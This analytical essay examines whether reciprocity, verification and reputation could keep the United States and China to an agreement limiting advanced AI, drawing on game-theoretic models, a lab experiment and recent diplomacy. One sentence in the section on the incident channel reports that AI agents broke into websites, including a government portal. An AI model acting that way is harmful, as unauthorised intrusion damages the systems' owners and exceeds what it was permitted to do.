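Much of the debate about reputation in security concerns resolve. Jonathan Mercer (1996) and Daryl Press (2005) doubted that backing down in one crisis does much harm in the next. Press argued that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time, and he found little evidence that they considered the other side's past conduct. The question has mattered in decisions about war. A 1965 Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation.

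Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, that reputation matters. Across many historical disputes, they found that countries that gave in were twice as likely to be challenged again as countries that stood firm or fought. They think sceptics missed this by studying what leaders said during crises, when leaders have fresh information from troop movements and diplomacy. Reputation matters more beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis. Past conduct can also shape a leader's view of an opponent's resolve without the leader mentioning it. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and countries that give in may be challenged again because they are weak rather than because of their reputation.

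Only part of this applies to security agreements, because a reputation for resolve differs from a reputation for keeping promises. The two largely coincide in a defence alliance, where keeping a promise means fighting, but they can conflict in arms control. A threatened state that breaks a missile cap may look less trustworthy but more willing to defend itself, and its government may think the gain outweighs the loss.

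Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument about timing is easier to apply. They argue that a reputation for resolve may prevent crises from starting, so those crises never enter the record. A reputation for cheating may similarly keep other states from proposing agreements, and research that looks only at the treaties a violator goes on to sign would miss that loss.

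## Could the threat of a renewed race hold an AI agreement together?

A government that thinks its survival is at stake may break its word and accept the damage to its reputation, so an agreement to limit advanced AI would need some other support, most obviously reciprocity. Suppose states A and B agree not to train AI systems beyond a certain level of capability. If A secretly trains a more capable one, B resumes its own development. A then loses its lead, and both are back in the race they signed the agreement to avoid.

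*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A as a test case. Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each state declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited facilities. If more than two states joined such a pause, the threat of a renewed race would be as hard to aim at a single violator as a threat to build missiles.

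AI poses a further problem because A might break the agreement and gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it need not fear the other states' response, before B responds. Better AI systems help researchers build still better ones, so even a short head start could grow into such a lead. The threat of reciprocity would then no longer deter A, just as it wouldn't if A's secret missiles could destroy B's forces before B built more. For the threat to work, B has to discover the breach and act on it before A's lead becomes decisive.

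### How fast does the response window close?

In Gan's model, one state leads another by six months. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly carries on, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It takes more than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part of it mainly through its own research.

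If both states comply, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speeds up by less than that because of diminishing returns, but the later a state starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up.

Whether the follower cheats depends on four payoffs. In Gan's example, labelled as in the repeated game, they are T = 3.2 for a state that advances while its rival waits, R = 2.5 for each state if both pause, P = 1 for each if both race, and S = 0.6 for a state that waits while its rival advances. The example assumes that survival is worth 1 unit to each state and control over the future another 4. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 units from a state's payoff,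 and developing AI subtracts 0.8. If both pause and expect to share control equally, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

A cheat whom inspectors catch within the response window gets P, because the other state restarts. Otherwise it gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32

This fraction, which also appeared in the condition for the longest tolerable detection lag, sets the lowest chance of discovery that deters a breach. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. If inspectors would discover a continuing breach at a rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, m must be at least 0.383 / w.

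Monitoring at a rate of m discoveries per month lowers each state's payoff by 27m units. A pause is worth only 1.5 units more than a race, so neither state will agree to a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, the window has to last at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
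|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than either state would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. The model no longer applies by then, because only about four months of the planned 36-month pause would remain, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states could not reach an agreement, because the catch-up time would have to be almost 14 months and it starts at 12.

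The agreement also ends sooner if the leader is slower to respond. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a discovery, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

### How much depends on assumed numbers?

Almost every input is an assumption. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost is also illustrative. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the general result that a pause becomes harder to protect as unused research capacity builds up.

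The two states' relative strength matters a great deal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. In that case, the states could never start a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. Gan also assumes a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond to a breach by the leader. If that time also shrinks because the leader's computing power is growing too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

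The model also assumes the decisive advantage that the objection is about, because it treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. Yet in Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still finishes first, because the follower's research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field at month 39.6. Being overtaken for a while is disastrous only if the follower can use its lead, for example to attack or coerce the leader.

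Deterring a breach also takes less monitoring than preventing one. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the states would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost them about 5 units each for a pause worth 1.5. A government that would lose its independence if it misjudged its rival may not be satisfied with monitoring that makes cheating only slightly worse for the rival than complying.

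Other omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, every discovery is true and public, so false alarms never restart the race. The monitoring cost covers money and staff but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle to arms control. On the other hand, Gan models only a single round of decisions, and states that expected to renew the agreement would have more to lose by cheating.

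### Can chips make cheating a bad bet?

The monitoring cost has such a large effect that cheaper verification could matter more than harsher threats. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building a security processor into AI chips so that others can verify claims about what each chip has done and will do. They think agreements based on such chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

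Defection is irrational when a state expects to gain less from it than it would lose in security as the agreement unravels. In Gan's example, a state gains 0.7 units from a successful breach and loses 1.5 from a discovered one, so a fairly small chance of discovery is enough to deter a breach. Aarne and Petrie likewise assume that states can deter attacks on the system by retaliating, provided they can detect the attacks.

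Their chance of detecting a violation depends on its size. Aarne and Petrie suggest, among other things, picking one in every thousand finished chips at random and examining it closely. The table applies that rate to different numbers of compromised chips, assuming the examination always reveals tampering.

| Compromised chips in production | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|
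| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

A state that wanted to train a powerful system on altered chips would need many of them and would probably be caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from the protected system may require compromising only one device. A state could also secretly stockpile ordinary chips. To guard against that, Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for violations too.

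Each state would also have to trust that its rival had not hidden a way around the protections. Two hostile blocs could each supply a processor for the chip, which would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. If the chips could confirm compliance without revealing what a laboratory was working on, they would do for AI what the factory sensor did for the INF Treaty. They would give the other side more time to respond to a breach, but wouldn't help if the breach was decisive as soon as it began.

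### Does shared danger restrain the racers?

In a missile race, the main danger to a state is what its rival might do. An AI race might also end in an accident that destroys both states, and that risk could give each a reason for restraint even without inspectors.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this question with a model of two profit-seeking firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm's AI outruns safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. In the main version of the model, each firm can always see how capable the other's AI is.

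The result depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At low risk, the firms race. Both earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety research, so they have no common interest in restraint.
- At middling risk, they may race or hold back. Both prefer joint restraint, but each would race if the other did. They can sustain restraint by threatening to race for ever after any departure, and the threat is credible because racing is the best answer to racing.
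- At high risk, an unrestricted race is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the time without danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

Reciprocity is therefore most useful in the middle range, which is also where secrecy does harm. If each firm can see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, a firm that cheats builds up a lead during the lag and keeps it after the other firm starts racing too. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to a constant risk, with the growth and discount rates from one of their examples.

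| Rate of disaster per period when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, since the firms race anyway |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The length of a period is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. The more dangerous it is to race, the longer the lag can be before the firms see each other's work, with restraint still possible. Restraint isn't guaranteed even then, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag under the weaker test that Fudenberg and Koh use for this version. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

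In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Tan considers two states that are already racing and must each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefits if AGI turns out to be safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it doesn't.

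Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, is worth 100 units to the state that deploys it first, and costs 10 to deploy. A catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Tan's:

- Deploying first gives 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −460.
- Letting the rival deploy first gives −0.5 × 1,000 = −500.

A state that deploys loses heavily, but it loses 40 units less than it would by coming second. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 10,000 units would not change this difference, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the state deploys or comes second. Tan concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to deter the race.

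This follows only if the rival will deploy regardless of what the first state does. If both waited, neither would suffer a catastrophe, and each would get 0 instead of −460. Tan leaves out that option because the model begins with the race already under way. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before a race begins and mutual restraint is stable when the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption about the rival. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, but in Tan's race, one state's restraint doesn't stop the other from deploying.

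The threat to resume a race can therefore hold an agreement together only while each side believes the other will stop. If A thinks B is about to deploy anyway, the size of the danger gives A no reason to wait.

### What did people do in a laboratory race?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment that paired people as rival technology companies, and analyses the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. They saw each other's choice after every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied received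 50 each.

Only players who won or tied risked losing all their earnings from the race because of unsafe choices. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who had always chosen unsafe development, and half that for someone who had done so half the time.

In the two riskier groups, players were clearly better off if both showed restraint. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safety would earn 59 units each. Two who never did could each expect 61 units in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. But cheating was tempting even in the 90 percent group, where a player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds against a rival who always played safe could expect about 99 units.

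From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. This contradicted the main prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices.

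Their most relevant finding, from further analysis of the data, was that the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high when the rival had just made one. This looks like reciprocity, but the link was weaker in the statistical model they had planned beforehand and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer choices in some versions of the analysis but, if anything, with riskier ones in a simpler version.

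The results make it more believable that a breach would bring a response in kind. They give less reason to think that the prospect of a response would prevent the breach, since players chose unsafe development more than half the time even though their rivals could see it immediately. However, the players had no agreement to break and could not talk to each other. One player's recklessness also could not destroy the other, whereas in an AI catastrophe it could.

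### Which assumption drives each result?

| | What rivals can see | Who bears the danger | What getting ahead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | A breach, at random, at a rate the states pay for | Both, and two racers create more danger than one | Full control, if the other side doesn't respond in time |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Everything at once, or everything after a lag | Both, and one racer creates as much danger as two | Higher profits, while the rival stays in business |
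| Tan | Plays no part | Both, whichever state deploys | Nearly everything |
| Laboratory race | Every choice, after each round | Only winners or tied players who took risks | A fixed prize |

Gan's agreement needs inspectors because a state that cheats alone runs only a moderate risk of catastrophe for a very large gain. If advancing alone carried a 35 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, the payoff from cheating alone (T) would fall to 2.45, just below the 2.5 from joint restraint, and neither state would want to cheat even if it was sure it wouldn't be caught.

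Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about dangerous technologies mainly because they assume that a lone racer creates the full danger and can avoid it by slowing down. They also assume that the racer's prize is limited. If a hidden lead let one firm shut the other down, the other could not punish it by racing, and restraint at moderate risk would fail whenever the lag was long enough for a firm to gain such a lead.

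Tan's result depends on the size of the prize as well as on the rival being certain to advance. In the example above, if the second state could count on 40 percent of the benefits of safe AGI, the advantage of deploying first would disappear. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, and also making developers liable for harm. An agreement that guaranteed each state a share would reduce the temptation to cheat without better detection, though a state with a decisive advantage might refuse to share.

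All three models start by assuming that both sides judge the danger alike, but governments may not. Tan considers the case where each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If A thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe in its own hands but a 40 percent chance in B's, then deploying first in the same example is 140 units better for A than coming second, up from 40. Here a greater fear of catastrophe makes A more eager to deploy.

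Disagreement can also undermine the threat to resume the race. Suppose B thinks a race carries a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of the 40 percent in Gan's example. B would then get 0.4 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it would not restart even after catching A cheating. If A knows this and thinks advancing alone is fairly safe, inspections won't deter it. Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather wait than respond. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

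## Would fear for its reputation keep a state to an AI agreement?

The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if other states discover a breach in time to respond. Otherwise, an AI agreement has to depend partly on what a violator would lose afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, but cannot switch off each other's AI chips. He writes that the great powers would then risk only minor material losses by violating the agreement, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which he considers uncertain.

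Finke assumes this as a pessimistic case and does not defend it at length. He probably understates reciprocity, since a violator would also face rivals who had resumed training. Even so, how much reputation a violator could lose matters.

Suppose cooperation with other states is worth 100 units to A over the coming decades. The table shows how many of those units A's leader expects to lose by breaching an AI agreement. The numbers are invented, except for 39 percent, which is the share of future losses that the leader with four years left counts in the earlier example.

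| What reduces the loss | Value | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others discover the breach | 50% | 50 |
| Chance that they believe the accusation | 60% | 30 |
| Share of A's cooperation that the breach puts in doubt | 40% | 12 |
| Share of the loss that A's leader counts | 39% | 4.7 |
| Share of the doubtful cooperation that others can afford to end | 50% | 2.3 |

None of these values is extreme, yet together they remove almost 98 percent of the loss.

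### Would other states see a breach?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin with simple methods, such as having inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A state could spread a forbidden training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too. Inspectors could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, which would hinder training but still let the chips serve customers. They could also repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though one that satisfied Washington and Beijing would be hard to build. Most of the methods the paper reviews need years of research before they can be used.

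Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that meaningful verification is almost impossible. They argue that the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a strong objection to limits on how states use AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Dodge and Hochberg also point to smuggling, such as a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would undermine a cap, but it would also undermine the strict export controls they recommend instead.

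Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, also expect states to distrust each other, but they propose an agreement anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes verification central so that neither the United States nor China would have to rely on the other's reputation. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Reputation could still help deter violations, because the same inspections would give other states the evidence they need to judge a violator.

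### Would they believe the accusation?

The closest American–Chinese precedent dates from September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking to steal trade secrets the year before and was preparing sanctions.

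Chinese intrusions into company networks then seemed to fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep decline, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges, the threat of sanctions, a reorganisation of the Chinese military and a shift to stealthier methods could all have contributed. In late 2018 American officials said that China was breaking its pledge, and prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and several other allies backed the accusation, and China denied it.

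The United States took about three years to make a detailed public case, and even then China could deny that it had ordered the thefts or that they were meant to help companies. A forbidden training run by a private company would raise the same difficulty, though rivals might blame the government anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Countries with less at stake might be more willing to accept a denial.

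Negotiators can remove some excuses in advance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a companion to a book by two MIRI researchers. It obliges each government to prevent forbidden development within its borders, so a government that blamed a company would be admitting its own breach. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a violator could not use a harmless purpose as an excuse.

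### Which other agreements would a breach put in doubt?

If states have separate reputations in different fields, breaking an AI agreement would mainly harm a state's reputation in fields where it faces similar pressures. A government that secretly trained a banned system because it feared falling behind militarily might also break promises about cyberattacks or automated weapons. Its partners would have less reason to doubt that it would honour a fisheries treaty.

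Events after the 2015 pledge broadly fit this. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on China, partly as a penalty for computer intrusions. In January 2020, little more than a year after accusing China of breaking the pledge, it signed a trade agreement with China that included protections for trade secrets. The agreement had its own dispute procedure and let the injured side impose tariffs. Washington kept negotiating, and it seems to have responded to its distrust by asking for stronger enforcement.

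Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would sign an AI agreement in order to cheat. As evidence, they say that China has long accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape the duties. They argue that American law would make companies in the United States obey an AI treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain if its rivals slowed down while it sped up.

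The 2015 pledge is better evidence for their view than trade disputes because, like an AI agreement, it concerned secret activity with a technology that is hard to monitor. Their argument about domestic law is less convincing. American law may make it hard for the government to cheat while a treaty is in force, but presidents have lawfully withdrawn from several treaties. China's partners may worry more about hidden breaches, while America's partners may worry more about open withdrawal.

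If most governments already agreed with Dodge and Hochberg, China would have little reputation left to lose. Inspections would then matter more for an agreement with China, but a poor reputation does not show that China would cheat if inspectors were likely to catch it.

### Whose reputation would suffer?

A leader may consider only the losses that come while he is in office, and partners may blame him personally for a breach. American–Chinese relations are unusually personal now. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing can hardly treat that as a promise about the next president, whose term begins in January 2029.

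Chinese commentary on the meeting focused on whether Washington would follow through. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi's view that the key was concrete action to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Wu Xinbo, dean of international studies at Fudan University, was reassured that losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, which is a judgement about the president rather than the country.

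He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told the same newspaper that the United States needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. The restriction did not break any published promise about AI, but it may still make Chinese officials doubt that goodwill between the presidents binds the rest of the American government. Because a state newspaper chose these comments, they are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what Chinese officials privately believe.

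### Would the violator still need partners?

Finke's caveat about trade matters most if the violator gains a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that the violator might then dominate other states or stop caring how they treat it. If advanced AI cut A's need for other states to a fifth of what it was, the expected loss in the table above would fall from 2.3 units to less than 0.5. Voters also might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

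Patell and Guest do not expect the reputational loss to disappear completely, because a country might prefer being rich and admired to ruling by force over countries that hate it. They also think a decisive advantage may not be possible, since a state would have to make itself almost safe from nuclear retaliation.

Until a state reaches that point, it needs other countries' help to build advanced AI. Dodge and Hochberg list the machines that print circuits on chips, chip designs, advanced packaging and skilled workers among the inputs concentrated in Western and allied countries. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. An American government that broke an AI agreement could therefore lose the help of countries whose equipment it needs. But those allies depend on American protection, so they might protest and still supply the equipment.

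Current export controls make it harder to threaten China in this way, because Washington cannot take away chips it already refuses to sell. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few. He thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. As those chips improve, China will lose less if other countries cut off its supply.

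A state that no longer needed partners might still fear the technology itself. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would not want to cheat, because nobody knows how to control it and building it would be suicide. The essay still calls for monitoring and, if necessary, military force, since some leaders might not be convinced. Trump does not seem convinced. He told other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though with some bad elements, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

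### Can a leading state show that it would not abuse its lead?

Finke assumes that the United States stays about seven months ahead of China. If a cap preserved that lead, Beijing would have to trust Washington both to keep to the cap and not to use its better AI against China. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. Rivals that doubted this might attack before the United States became too strong.

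A promise alone is weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make it too. Spending to demonstrate good intentions does not solve the problem. Suppose avoiding such an attack is worth 50 units to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 100 by later abusing its lead. If Washington can avoid the attack by spending 40 units on a show of goodwill, a restrained government gains 10 units and an aggressive one gains 110. Both would spend the 40 units, so Beijing cannot tell from the spending which kind of government it faces.

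A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would forfeit only if it abused its lead. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100 units. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This plan has serious difficulties, because advanced AI might make the United States so rich that the deposit no longer mattered, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

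They also propose less drastic measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. The details of that control would matter, because one earlier bill required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and great power may alter what the same people want.

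Partial reassurance might be enough if China is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage from AI. Suppose China would attack only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would use AI to threaten China's survival. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would refrain from attacking only if it put the chance of abuse at 20 percent or less. If it saw a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, it could tolerate a chance of abuse of up to 67 percent.

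Recent American statements are unlikely to reassure Beijing. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, and Bessent said that the United States was ahead and must stay ahead (both quoted in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely and getting no clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, measuring the lead more accurately will not make Washington comfortable with a cap.

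### What have the two governments promised about AI?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Nobody outside the two governments can check whether they are keeping to it. Neither seems to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so even full compliance would reveal little about how either would behave under a demanding AI agreement.

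The United States and China made their next pledges on AI in 2026. Their officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but their governments announced a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely, although the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

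The Shenzhen meeting produced a broader but much vaguer understanding. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

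A promise this vague puts little of a state's reputation at stake. If China launched a fully automated cyberattack, it could say that it had never agreed to Bessent's version of the promise, or that the attack was not a major military action. The United States could use the second excuse too.

The incident channel is a better test, because a failure to use it could become public. Daily Sabah reports that AI agents from the American company OpenAI have already hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese network and Washington knew but stayed silent, Beijing might learn of it from the victim. Prompt warnings would give each government a small record of reliability, though reporting an accident is far easier than giving up a military advantage.

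Concern for its reputation can make a state keep an agreement only if it has made one, and neither government is close to accepting a cap on training. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### How could an agreement raise the reputational stake?

The simplest improvement would be for both governments to sign and publish one text that defines its terms. Other states could then tell whether either government had broken it. Finke asks what conditions should let the parties relax a cap, and ranks accuracy about the remaining danger first, national sovereignty second, and ease of verification third. If reputation is the main reason to comply, verification should probably rank higher, because observers cannot blame a state for raising its limit too early if nobody can tell whether the condition was met.

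Credible findings by inspectors would help more. In the companion draft treaty, an international agency keeps information about declared training confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give every party enough information to judge for itself. A council of 15 approves special inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council. That membership reflects who has the power, but the council might deadlock if one member accused the other.

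In the example at the start, suppose that inspections raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 percent, and that a trusted agency raised the chance that others believed the finding from 60 to 90 percent. The leader's expected loss would rise from 2.3 units to 5.6. The larger loss could change a close decision but would not deter a leader who expected a decisive advantage.

An agreement could also provide benefits that a violator would lose. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. Under the companion draft, only members may own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make such chips. This would give most countries a strong reason to stay in good standing, but it would restrain the United States and China less because they have the largest AI industries. Expelling either country would also free it from inspection, so it would be safer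 to withhold a violator's benefits while keeping it bound by the rules. For China, those benefits could include chips it cannot now buy because of American export controls, although selling them would also make China better able to race if the agreement collapsed.

Finally, a withdrawal clause lets a government that cares about its reputation leave openly instead of cheating in secret. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. He wants the parties to be able to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. As with the NPT, the notice period would protect the remaining parties less against a member that had prepared before announcing its departure.
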